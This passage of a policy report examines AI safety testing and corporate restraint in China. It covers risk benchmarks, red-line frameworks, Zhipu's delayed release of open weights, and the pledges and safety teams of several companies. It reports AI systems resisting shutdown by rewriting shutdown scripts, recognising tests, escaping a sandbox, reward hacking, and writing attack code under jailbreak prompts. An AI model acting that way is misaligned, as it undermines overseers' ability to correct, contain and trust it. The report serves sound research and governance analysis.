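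The count of papers is less useful for judging who could influence Beijing. Its key groups include Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States. Some of the research also uses the broader Chinese sense of *anquan*. FLAMES, a set of test questions from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. The count doesn't show how much money or computing power the state devotes to safety compared with building stronger models.

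The figures are also more than two years old, and Concordia AI published a new edition in July 2026. Researchers have since moved closer to the problems that worry Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi. AI Safety in China (2025) picked out several papers from a single month:

- Yang Yaodong of Peking University helped lead a project that trained a model to check its own reasoning for deception while it was thinking. The training rewarded honest reasoning as well as safe answers. Deceptive behaviour fell by 43.8 percent on the team's own tests.
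- Yang Min's team at Fudan University planted hints that a model was under evaluation and read its reasoning for signs that it had noticed. Models that noticed tended to behave more safely, and more capable models did this more often.
- A team led from Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus reported that it could train dangerous knowledge out of a model at a cost of about 0.15 percent of its general usefulness. Researchers in Hong Kong and at Carnegie Mellon found that many such methods only suppress the knowledge, which returns after a little retraining.

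The Hong Kong result is a particular problem for Chinese developers who release open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain those models. The Fudan result matters to testers everywhere. If stronger models behave better when they notice they are being tested, a good score becomes weaker evidence of safety with each generation.

Some of the scientists who issue warnings now also build tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposed a framework for evaluating frontier risks. Zeng Yi is the last author, and most of the team belongs to his Beijing institute.

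### How the Risk Monitoring Platform scores a model

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. It tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The scoring has four steps:

1. Testers run capability benchmarks, sets of tasks with scorable answers, to find out how much a model knows or can do in a dangerous field.
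2. They run safety benchmarks to find out whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) and answers honestly.
3. The results give the model a capability score and a safety score in each area.
4. Testers derive a risk index for each area, which is high when a model is capable and poorly protected.

Concordia AI published results from the first report in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. The table gives some of them.

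| Benchmark | Type | What it measures | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Capability | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 | Capability | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Capability | Hacking puzzles | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| LAB-Bench SeqQA | Capability | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, human level 79 |
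| SOSBench-Bio | Safety | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of requests; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| StrongReject | Safety | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Safety | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

MASK is part of the loss-of-control area because a dishonest model might misreport its abilities or actions. It measures loss-of-control risk only indirectly, since a model can lie in a test without being able to escape human control.

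A simple invented index shows why safeguards matter as much as ability. It multiplies a model's capability score by the share of protection that is missing, though Concordia AI's own weighting may differ. Model A scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety, so its index is 80 × 0.10, or 8. Model B is less capable, at 60, but scores only 50 for safety, so its index is 60 × 0.50, or 30. If someone downloads model A and strips out safeguards until its safety score is 30, its index rises to 80 × 0.70, or 56. That is seven times as high as before, although the model's capability is unchanged.

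The first report tracked the highest index any model had reached so far. Over a year this record rose 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. One reckless developer can raise the record even if all the others improve, so these increases do not show how the typical model changed.

The results also did not split clearly by country. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk indices throughout. The indices for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. The sharp increase in loss-of-control risk came from Grok, an American model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were far more capable than others but about equally safe.

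In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that a company can train a model to refuse a known kind of request and then check the result, but honest behaviour during a long task is harder to specify and check. Chinese regulators also require companies to test whether models refuse forbidden requests, but require no comparable test for loss of control.

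Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July 2026. In its August update, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A new version can change what a score means, so the jump may not be comparable with the 17 to 50 percent rises of 2025. Crossing the threshold brings a developer bad publicity, but Concordia AI has no power to hold back a model.

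### A test that DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, commissioned an outside assessment of its model and allowed unflattering results to be published in November 2026. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the platform's four areas and also covers harmful manipulation. The two sides agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

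The testers ran DeepSeek's model with and without guardrails, the extra protections that a company can place around a model on its own servers. They compared it with its predecessor and with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas. It was also substantially safer than its predecessor.

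The details are less reassuring:

- **Cyberattacks.** The model can help a user find and exploit software flaws. It cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- **Biology.** It did better than human baselines on some benchmarks, and might help a user troubleshoot laboratory work that has both peaceful and dangerous uses.
- **Jailbreaks.** When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, depending on the area.
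- **Shutdown.** Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off. With guardrails it did so in 12 percent.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 90 in ordinary use but 40 under attack. Guardrails that add 30 points would raise the score under attack to 70, still well short of 90. Someone running a downloaded copy may have none of those guardrails.

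The shutdown figures are the closest thing yet to the evidence Chinese experts would need to persuade leaders that China's own models could escape control. However, Concordia AI urges caution in interpreting them because it often found signs that the model recognised it was being tested. The model might have treated the test as a puzzle to be solved by rewriting the script, or it might have behaved better than it would in real use. It also showed little ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long. An official could reasonably conclude that the tendency to resist shutdown exists but that this model, at least, lacks the means to do serious harm with it.

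The evidence is also limited because the testers used the company's interface and had no access to the model's internals, so they could not test what an attacker could do by downloading the weights and retraining them. Another limitation is that Concordia AI published a risk framework in the same month with Zhipu, a competitor of DeepSeek, though nothing indicates that this affected the results.

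### CAICT's tests

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, is much closer to the state than Concordia AI. It began its *anquan* benchmark in April 2024 and runs it with the industry alliance it manages. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes the 2026 round. Companies register, and CAICT runs the tests in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results.

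The round has five categories: models, platforms for developing them, applications, AI tools that improve security, and infrastructure. The tests range from the security of coding models to the security of AI smartphones. One test measures how much of its coding an AI system does autonomously. This could help officials follow progress towards self-improving AI, although the test may be included simply to show how productive the tools are.

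Much of CAICT's published work concerns content. With the payments company Ant Group, it tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. In its November 2025 report, CAICT acknowledged that foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with national laws, policies and values. AI Safety in China found it surprising that the report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, because CAICT's president had publicly stressed those dangers.

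The tests of coding models are the main exception. CAICT examined 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Most of the models therefore lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

CAICT obtained this result with three kinds of task. When non-expert testers described what they wanted in words, the models produced functional attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of more advanced prompt attacks. When testers supplied code and asked for a malicious rewrite, the models resisted 53.7 percent of the time. CAICT considered the third task, explaining code, less open to misuse.

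These are serious findings from a body inside a ministry, on a danger that already concerns Chinese security officials. But CAICT published most of its results without naming the models, so a bank choosing a coding model could not have learned which two CAICT rated high-risk. Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek therefore had little reason to fear losing customers.

Other Chinese researchers were less alarmed about cyberattacks then. A team from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench, which tests models against several machines with real defences. Seven leading models completed some simple tasks, did much worse on complex networks and never got past defences such as a web firewall. The team concluded that the models of the time did not yet pose a significant threat. Both findings can be true, because a model may write working attack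 code for a beginner and still fail to break into a well-defended company by itself. PACEbench dates from 2025, so its conclusion may not hold for the models of late 2026.

### Red lines and yellow lines

The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025 sets red lines and, below them, early-warning indicators called yellow lines. If a model is below the yellow lines, in the green zone, the developer may release it and keep monitoring it. If it is between the yellow and red lines, in the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control how people use it. If it crosses a red line, it enters the red zone, and the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

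The yellow zone corresponds to the second level of restraint, limiting a release. The red zone can reach the third level, stopping training.

As a hypothetical example, a model might cross the yellow line for cyberattacks if it let a beginner exploit known software flaws, and the red line if it could break into a well-defended company without help. The DeepSeek model would then be in the yellow zone, and its developer would have to control how people used it, which a developer cannot do after publishing a model's weights.

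In the laboratory's first round of evaluations, every recent frontier model fell into the green or yellow zone. None crossed a red line, so the framework has not yet had its hardest test, which would be a result that called for a company to stop. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) updates the work and adds ways to reduce the risks. According to AI45Lab, the laboratory's site for the framework, the tests cover dishonesty under pressure, "sandbagging" (hiding an ability during a test), self-replication, and fraud committed by groups of AI agents working together.

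Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, took up the problem of downloadable models. Five of the contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Zhipu, which publishes such models itself. They keep the red and yellow lines of the framework's second version and use four considerations to decide how much margin of safety a release needs:

- where and under what rules people will use the model;
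- who might misuse it;
- which dangerous abilities it has;
- how well society could withstand an attack.

Their main conclusion is that developers of open-weight models should act on warning signs earlier than others. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block an account or correct a fault. Once the weights are public, all of that depends on people the company does not know. If a company with a closed model added safeguards at a score of 70 on some cyber benchmark, for example, the developer of an open one might have to do so at 50. (The numbers are invented.)

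Tse and colleagues also give reasons not to exaggerate the danger. The largest open models need so much computing power that, for now, mainly well-resourced attackers could retrain and run them. This reassurance is fragile because, as Tse and colleagues also point out, a single stripped-down copy can spread to many users. Open models also let outside researchers check a developer's claims and let defenders work on their own machines. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in this way in July 2026 to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

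They deliberately left loss of control off their list of the risks that open release makes worse, because they saw no substantial evidence that open models are more dangerous than closed ones in this respect. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Concordia AI's DeepSeek test, published the same month, arguably provides some. The model rewrote its shutdown scripts more than three times as often without guardrails as with them, and a downloaded copy can be run without them.

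Zhipu, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models, helped write non-binding guidance under which developers of such models should be more cautious than their closed competitors.

### What foreign testers have found

The British AI Security Institute has tested Chinese models too. In July 2026 *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported the British institute's finding that a user could get around DeepSeek's cyber safeguards by asking again. In August, according to Reuters, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed one of the British institute's sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments for tests.

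These results are independent of any Chinese organisation and match Concordia AI's and CAICT's findings of weak protection against misuse. They may have less effect in Beijing, where officials could dismiss a British government test of a leading Chinese model as part of the rivalry over AI. Officials would find it harder to dismiss the same finding from CAICT.

Chinese developers' own papers contain milder incidents. Colville reviewed these papers in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* and found agents that used network access their sandboxes already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. No company reported an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or damaged an outside organisation. All the models showed reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. In a June 2026 paper, Alibaba researchers described this as an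 unavoidable result of prolonged training towards an imperfect goal, not a fault that could be patched.

Colville, who previously covered Chinese AI for China Media Project, thinks a Chinese laboratory might never tell the public about an escape like OpenAI's. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American companies have no general duty to publish incidents either, but OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026. Colville also says that Zhipu published a list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3, then removed it and said future findings would go through state databases. Chinese officials may therefore know about dangerous behaviour that hasn't been made public, and outsiders can't judge how they respond to it.

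### Whether a result has held back a model

A safety test can delay a model's release only if someone has the result before launch. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them. Nine models, about 1% of the 857, had results at or before launch.

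The share would probably be higher for recent flagship models, because the sample goes back to a time when few developers anywhere tested for dangerous abilities. Companies may also test in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Still, it found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a frontier text model for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

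Two months later, DeepSeek's assessment covered all three. The number in the model's name, 0813, appears to be a date. If so, Concordia AI published its findings more than three months after the model was ready, which was too late to affect the launch unless DeepSeek saw early results.

The companies also differ in their willingness to disclose information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted in December that Zhipu had shared more about how it assesses risk, but called outside reviews across the industry "far from independent". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered the institute's survey for the July 2026 edition. The American developer xAI and France's Mistral did not answer either. Reviewers gave the industry its lowest marks for existential safety, so weak preparation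 for loss of control is not limited to Chinese companies. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk, so its reviewers may be harder to satisfy than others.

According to a summary in ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explained that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". A company that found a dangerous ability in its model would largely decide for itself whether to postpone the launch. By contrast, a chatbot that fails the CAC's content tests cannot open to the public.

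The closest candidate for a release delayed by a test is GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in stages in 2026. It would qualify if Zhipu held back the weights because of a worrying test result.

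## What Chinese AI companies have promised and what they have done

Zhipu (Z.ai) held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for up to two weeks in August 2026, citing cybersecurity. Most leading Chinese developers have promised in general terms to test their models and manage risks. Zhipu was by then one of three that had also signed an international promise not to develop or release a model they cannot make safe. None of these companies faces a penalty for breaking either promise.

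### The commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which CAICT manages. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) names eight of them: the startups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI; the technology giants Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei; and iFlytek, an older AI company. ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot are not among the eight, but they may be among the nine it does not name.

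The signatories agreed to identify and reduce risks throughout the development of their AI. They also made six specific pledges:

1. Give resources to dedicated safety teams.
2. Test models rigorously for safety and security, for example by red-teaming.
3. Strengthen data security.
4. Make AI software and hardware more secure.
5. Be more transparent and allow outside oversight.
6. Advance research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and for embodied AI, such as robots.

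A company could keep all six pledges without delaying a product. The testing pledge comes closest to restraint, but it does not commit a company to any particular response when a model does badly on the tests. The pledges on data and infrastructure concern *anquan* in the sense of security, because they mainly protect a company's systems from attackers.

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used in safety tests, so that it could compile good practice for the industry. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk, and cited the published frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. The companies are reporting on themselves to a body that is collecting good practice, and no independent party checks their answers. CAICT does have some informal leverage through its certificates for AI models.

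Concordia AI called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. That may well be true, but the earlier positions were weak, and the July 2025 revision did not define the frontier risks it added.

### What the Seoul commitments add

Developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before the Chinese pledge. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The table shows the two texts side by side.

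| Subject | AIIA commitments (2024) | Seoul commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Dedicated safety teams | Clear roles and enough resources, with no separate team required |
| Testing | Rigorous tests such as red-teaming | Risk assessment before release and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| Data | Stronger data security | No separate pledge |
| Infrastructure | More secure software and hardware | Protection of unreleased model weights against theft and insiders |
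| Openness | More transparency and outside oversight | Public reporting on how the company keeps its promises, with exceptions for sensitive information |
| Research | Frontier safety, agents and embodied AI | Continued investment in assessing and reducing risk |
| Risk thresholds | None | Each company defines the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable |
| Stopping | None | No development or release if the company cannot keep risk below its threshold |
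| Publication | Details to CAICT on request | A public safety framework in time for the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| Penalty | None | None |

The pledge on stopping matters most here because it can reach the third level of restraint. A company that keeps it may have to give up training a model. Three Chinese companies have made this pledge, which no regulator has required of them.

But each company sets its own threshold, and the promise means little until it has done so. There is no sign that Zhipu published a framework in time for the Paris summit. The closest substitute is the risk framework for open-weight models that three of its employees helped Concordia AI write in November 2026, but it is guidance for developers in general. If Zhipu had promised never to publish the weights of a model that could break into a well-defended company by itself, outsiders could test GLM-5.3 to check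 whether Zhipu had kept its promise.

### How Zhipu held back GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls.

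Zhipu created part of the danger on purpose by training the model to find flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Zhipu did not intend the model to also become much better at exploiting those flaws, but its score on one exploitation benchmark more than doubled.

The delay applied to downloads, but customers could already use GLM-5.3 through subscriptions costing $18 to $168 a month, or pay to connect their own software to it. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Zhipu limited the sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners and added safeguards to make the model reject malicious requests from everyone else.

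A short delay can help in cybersecurity by giving defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. Zhipu said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. If volunteers could repair 200 of these serious flaws a week (a hypothetical rate), they would fix fewer than half in two weeks. The same delay would help much less with a model that helped people make a virus, because no one can fix people's vulnerability to a virus in two weeks.

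Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of open weights. Concordia AI has an interest in such a milestone and later wrote a framework with Zhipu. But the claim is narrow, and a single earlier example would disprove it.

Citing safety as the reason for a delay was newer than the delay itself. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American. That gap was nearly as long as Zhipu's, and Wagner's remark implies that Moonshot had not publicly attributed it to safety. A company can profit from such a gap because nobody else can offer the model until the weights are out.

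Zhipu would have lost little by being the only seller of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and may have earned money it needed. Its shares fell nearly 4 percent on the day of the announcement, and Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, called its commercial position "completely unsustainable" because growing use of agents would raise its costs.

Zhipu also set the length of the delay before it had finished the tests. A company willing to withhold the weights permanently would more likely have waited for the results before setting a release date.

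### The release and its licence

noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release of the weights to 25 August, three days before Zhipu's deadline. DeepLearning.AI's article, written in the week when Zhipu released a smaller model, still described the weights as pending, so the exact day is uncertain. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* confirms that Zhipu kept its promise to publish.

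Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Its new licence for GLM-5.3 keeps nearly the same terms but requires providers with revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review. Companies that large are among the providers best able to add their own safeguards, while criminals who download the weights will ignore the licence. The clause may still give Zhipu some influence over how the largest cloud companies offer its model.

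OpenAI and Anthropic went further with their own strongest hacking models, limiting access to organisations that register. Zhipu's controls on access effectively ended when it published the weights. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". As a competitor, OpenAI had its own reasons to say so, but Zhipu itself acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

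### GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.4

Zhipu did not apply the same caution to every model. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that Zhipu had identified itself as the maker of Ox Alpha, a model that people had been trying out without knowing who made it. Zhipu released the model's weights with the announcement, under the MIT licence and with no waiting period. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, against 753 billion for GLM-5.3. Zhipu may have judged the smaller model too weak to need a delay, or may have finished testing it while it was anonymous, but without a published threshold outsiders cannot tell which.

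Zhipu held back more with GLM-5.4, which it announced on 23 November. It put the model straight into its chat service and its subscriptions for programmers. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) reports that Zhipu will publish the weights once its safety measures are complete. According to Xataka, Zhipu set no date for this, and software developers also cannot connect their products to the model until the safety evaluation is over. An open-ended delay is better evidence of caution than one that ends on a fixed day, because its length can depend on what the tests find.

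Xataka suspects a commercial motive for the delay. Zhipu had been raising prices since GLM-5.1. Now that its models are well known, it can charge for access as OpenAI and Anthropic do, with safety as the official reason. Its next model, which it describes as significantly larger, is due soon. Zhipu could address this suspicion by publishing the test results that the delay depends on.

### Moonshot's limits on hacking

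When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice environments. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 percent in Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 percent.

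The restricted model failed 19 percent of the tasks, compared with 9.5 percent for the unrestricted one. It still completed most of them and outperformed its predecessor, probably because general programming skill also helps with hacking. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them, and someone who downloads it can train the refusals away. If the relevant data was removed from training instead, an attacker has to supply that knowledge. But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and K3 was already public. A well-funded attacker could therefore start from K3 and put the cyber training back in.

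Moonshot also stated a general aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is the clearest limit on dangerous capability in any of the Chinese companies' autumn announcements, but it allows Moonshot to release more dangerous models as other laboratories advance. If the best model anywhere scores 80 on a test of hacking, Moonshot may publish one that scores 75. If an American laboratory then reaches 95, even with a model whose weights it never publishes, Moonshot could publish one that scores 90 and still keep its word.

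A week earlier, Beijing had proposed export controls on some AI tools for hacking, so another possible explanation is that Moonshot was preparing for a legal requirement. The weights came out on 4 November, twelve days after the model went on sale. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two conditions in the licence, and both are commercial. Companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need an agreement with Moonshot before they sell the model as a service, and the most popular products must display its name.

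### New safety staff at ByteDance and research at DeepSeek

In 2026 ByteDance set up two departments that do different work, one for AI data and safety and one for alignment. The data and safety department, which TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described in August, grew out of a data team. Its staff collect, clean and check the data that goes into ByteDance's models.

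The unit that matters for catastrophic risk is Model-Alignment & Preparedness, a department of ByteDance's AI research arm, Seed, which announced it internally in October. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that the department's head, Yan Lin, answers directly to the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui. The department takes over the Responsible AI team and part of the team that trains chat models. It will write rules for how models should behave, test models, train them to follow the rules and monitor risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

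Chinese media called Seed the first frontier lab in China with a separate department of this kind. Other labs had mostly left such work to their legal compliance staff.

Seed planned to hire ten researchers at first, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed also promised them computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building its frontier models. If ByteDance keeps the promise, it will be making a real sacrifice, because Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips. Developers told Asia Society in July that the shortage left less computing capacity for safety testing.

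The reports do not say whether the department can stop a release. Wu is responsible for both the models and the people who check them, so he would settle any dispute between the checkers and the developers. Seed's recruitment post, quoted in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, presented safety as a capability that will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. On that reasoning, the department exists to help release models safely, which would make it harder for its staff to argue against releasing one at all.

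DeepSeek has done more to inform outsiders than to limit itself. In October, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. The outside assessment that DeepSeek had paid for came out a month later. Other developers can use the methods and critics can use the assessment, so both are more valuable than a pledge. Neither is known to have delayed a DeepSeek model.

### Why companies publish weights and what they give up

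Open weights help Chinese companies in several ways, most of them unrelated to safety. Three days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines, so it can reach more users than Moonshot's chips could serve.

The state also benefits from open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that openness offsets China's shortage of computing power and gives domestic chipmakers a model to optimise their products for. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* adds that openness puts Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may win goodwill while American companies keep even their older models closed.

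The companies also defend open models on safety grounds. Moonshot says they let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old, neglected systems. Zhipu offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and said that an open world needed "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. After Hugging Face was broken into, it used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate, which gave Zhipu a strong example. A short delay strengthens this case, because Zhipu can present itself as both open and careful.

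Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can no longer switch it off, restrict it or repair it, so any restraint of the second level has to happen before publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes that developers open a model in stages, and only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks.

Open weights also weaken restraint at the third level, because one company's pause achieves less when its rivals already have the model it would build on. Zhipu made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, and GLM-5.2 was already public. If Zhipu had stopped before making GLM-5.3, another laboratory with enough computing power and suitable practice tasks could have trained GLM-5.2 in the same direction.

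Customers also make it harder for Zhipu to stop publishing its models' weights. The financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on its own servers, according to Xataka. Companies like that chose GLM because they could download it, and if Zhipu stopped publishing weights, they would have a reason to switch to a competitor that still did. Chinese laboratory heads told Asia Society in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models, and they described Alibaba's decision to keep some of its models closed as a business matter.

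Chinese officials may be worried about open releases. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that as Chinese models approach the frontier, open releases could spread powerful abilities beyond Beijing's control. It cites a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models.

### Where each act falls on the scale of restraint

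| Act | Level | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| AIIA commitments, December 2024 | 1 | Testing and reports to CAICT, with no duty to delay |
| Seoul commitments, signed by Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI | 3 on paper | A promise to stop if risks are intolerable, but without a known threshold |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 2 | Weights delayed for up to two weeks and exploit features restricted |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 | None | Weights published with the announcement |
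| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 2 | Hacking ability reduced because the weights would be public |
| ByteDance's alignment department, October 2026 | 1 | Testing and monitoring, with no known power to stop a release |
| DeepSeek's research and outside assessment, autumn 2026 | 1 | Published methods and results |
| GLM-5.4, November 2026 | 2 | Weights delayed without a fixed date |

Moonshot's case fits the scale least well. The company changed the training but did not pause or shrink it, and it used substantially more computing power in K3.1 Pro's later training than in K3's.

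None of these acts was a pause in training. The Seoul signatories have promised to pause under certain conditions, but neither Zhipu's delays nor Moonshot's filtering interrupted the development of stronger models. In August, Wagner described a two-week delay in releasing weights as a first. This is indirect evidence that no Chinese company had publicly paused training for safety before then, since Wagner would probably have mentioned a larger step. A company could still have paused without telling anyone.

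Delays can also be mistaken for restraint. UA.News' *Chinese AI company Z.AI falls behind schedule on new model*, citing The Japan Times, says that Zhipu (Z.AI) fell behind schedule on its next flagship model. The report links slower progress in Chinese AI to American chip limits and to efforts by OpenAI and Anthropic to stop other developers from training on their models' answers. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses access to computing capacity abroad. That slowdown would last only as long as the shortage of computing capacity.

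## How far expert concern has entered Chinese policy

Chinese officials now describe the risk of losing control of AI in terms that the country's scientists were using years earlier. Between September 2024 and November 2026, the idea spread from a technical committee's framework to a speech by Xi Jinping and an article in the Party's theory journal. Binding rules have changed much less, and none known to be in force would stop a company from training or releasing a model on the grounds that people might lose control of it.

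### Four tests of influence

Chinese officials seldom say whose advice they took, so outsiders have to infer influence from the texts and from what happened around them. Four tests help:

1. Priority: Chinese experts made the point in public before officials did. This is the easiest test to pass, and officials and experts may both have taken the idea from a third source.
2. Wording: the official text repeats a phrase, list or category that belongs to the experts. A general word such as *anquan* proves little.
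3. Drafting: experts who held the concern worked on the text or formally advised the people who wrote it.
4. Force: the text obliges somebody to do something, and an authority can enforce it.

Experts called for protections for delivery riders before the government did, and they helped shape the binding rules that followed. Xi's 2023 endorsement of human control of AI used nearly the same words as Xue Lan's committee had two years before, but it didn't require companies to do anything.

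### A Party decision and a speech at Davos

In July 2024, a Party decision promised a system for overseeing AI *anquan* (safety or security). Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi had signed the call for a training pause 16 months earlier, so expert concern came before the promise, but nothing in its wording is distinctive enough to trace to a scientist. A decision of this rank binds no developer directly, but ministries have to show that they are carrying it out, which may help explain why the first AI Safety Governance Framework appeared two months later. The decision left open what the new system should prevent. In August 2024, Sheehan judged that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still entangled with geopolitical competition and technological advancement.

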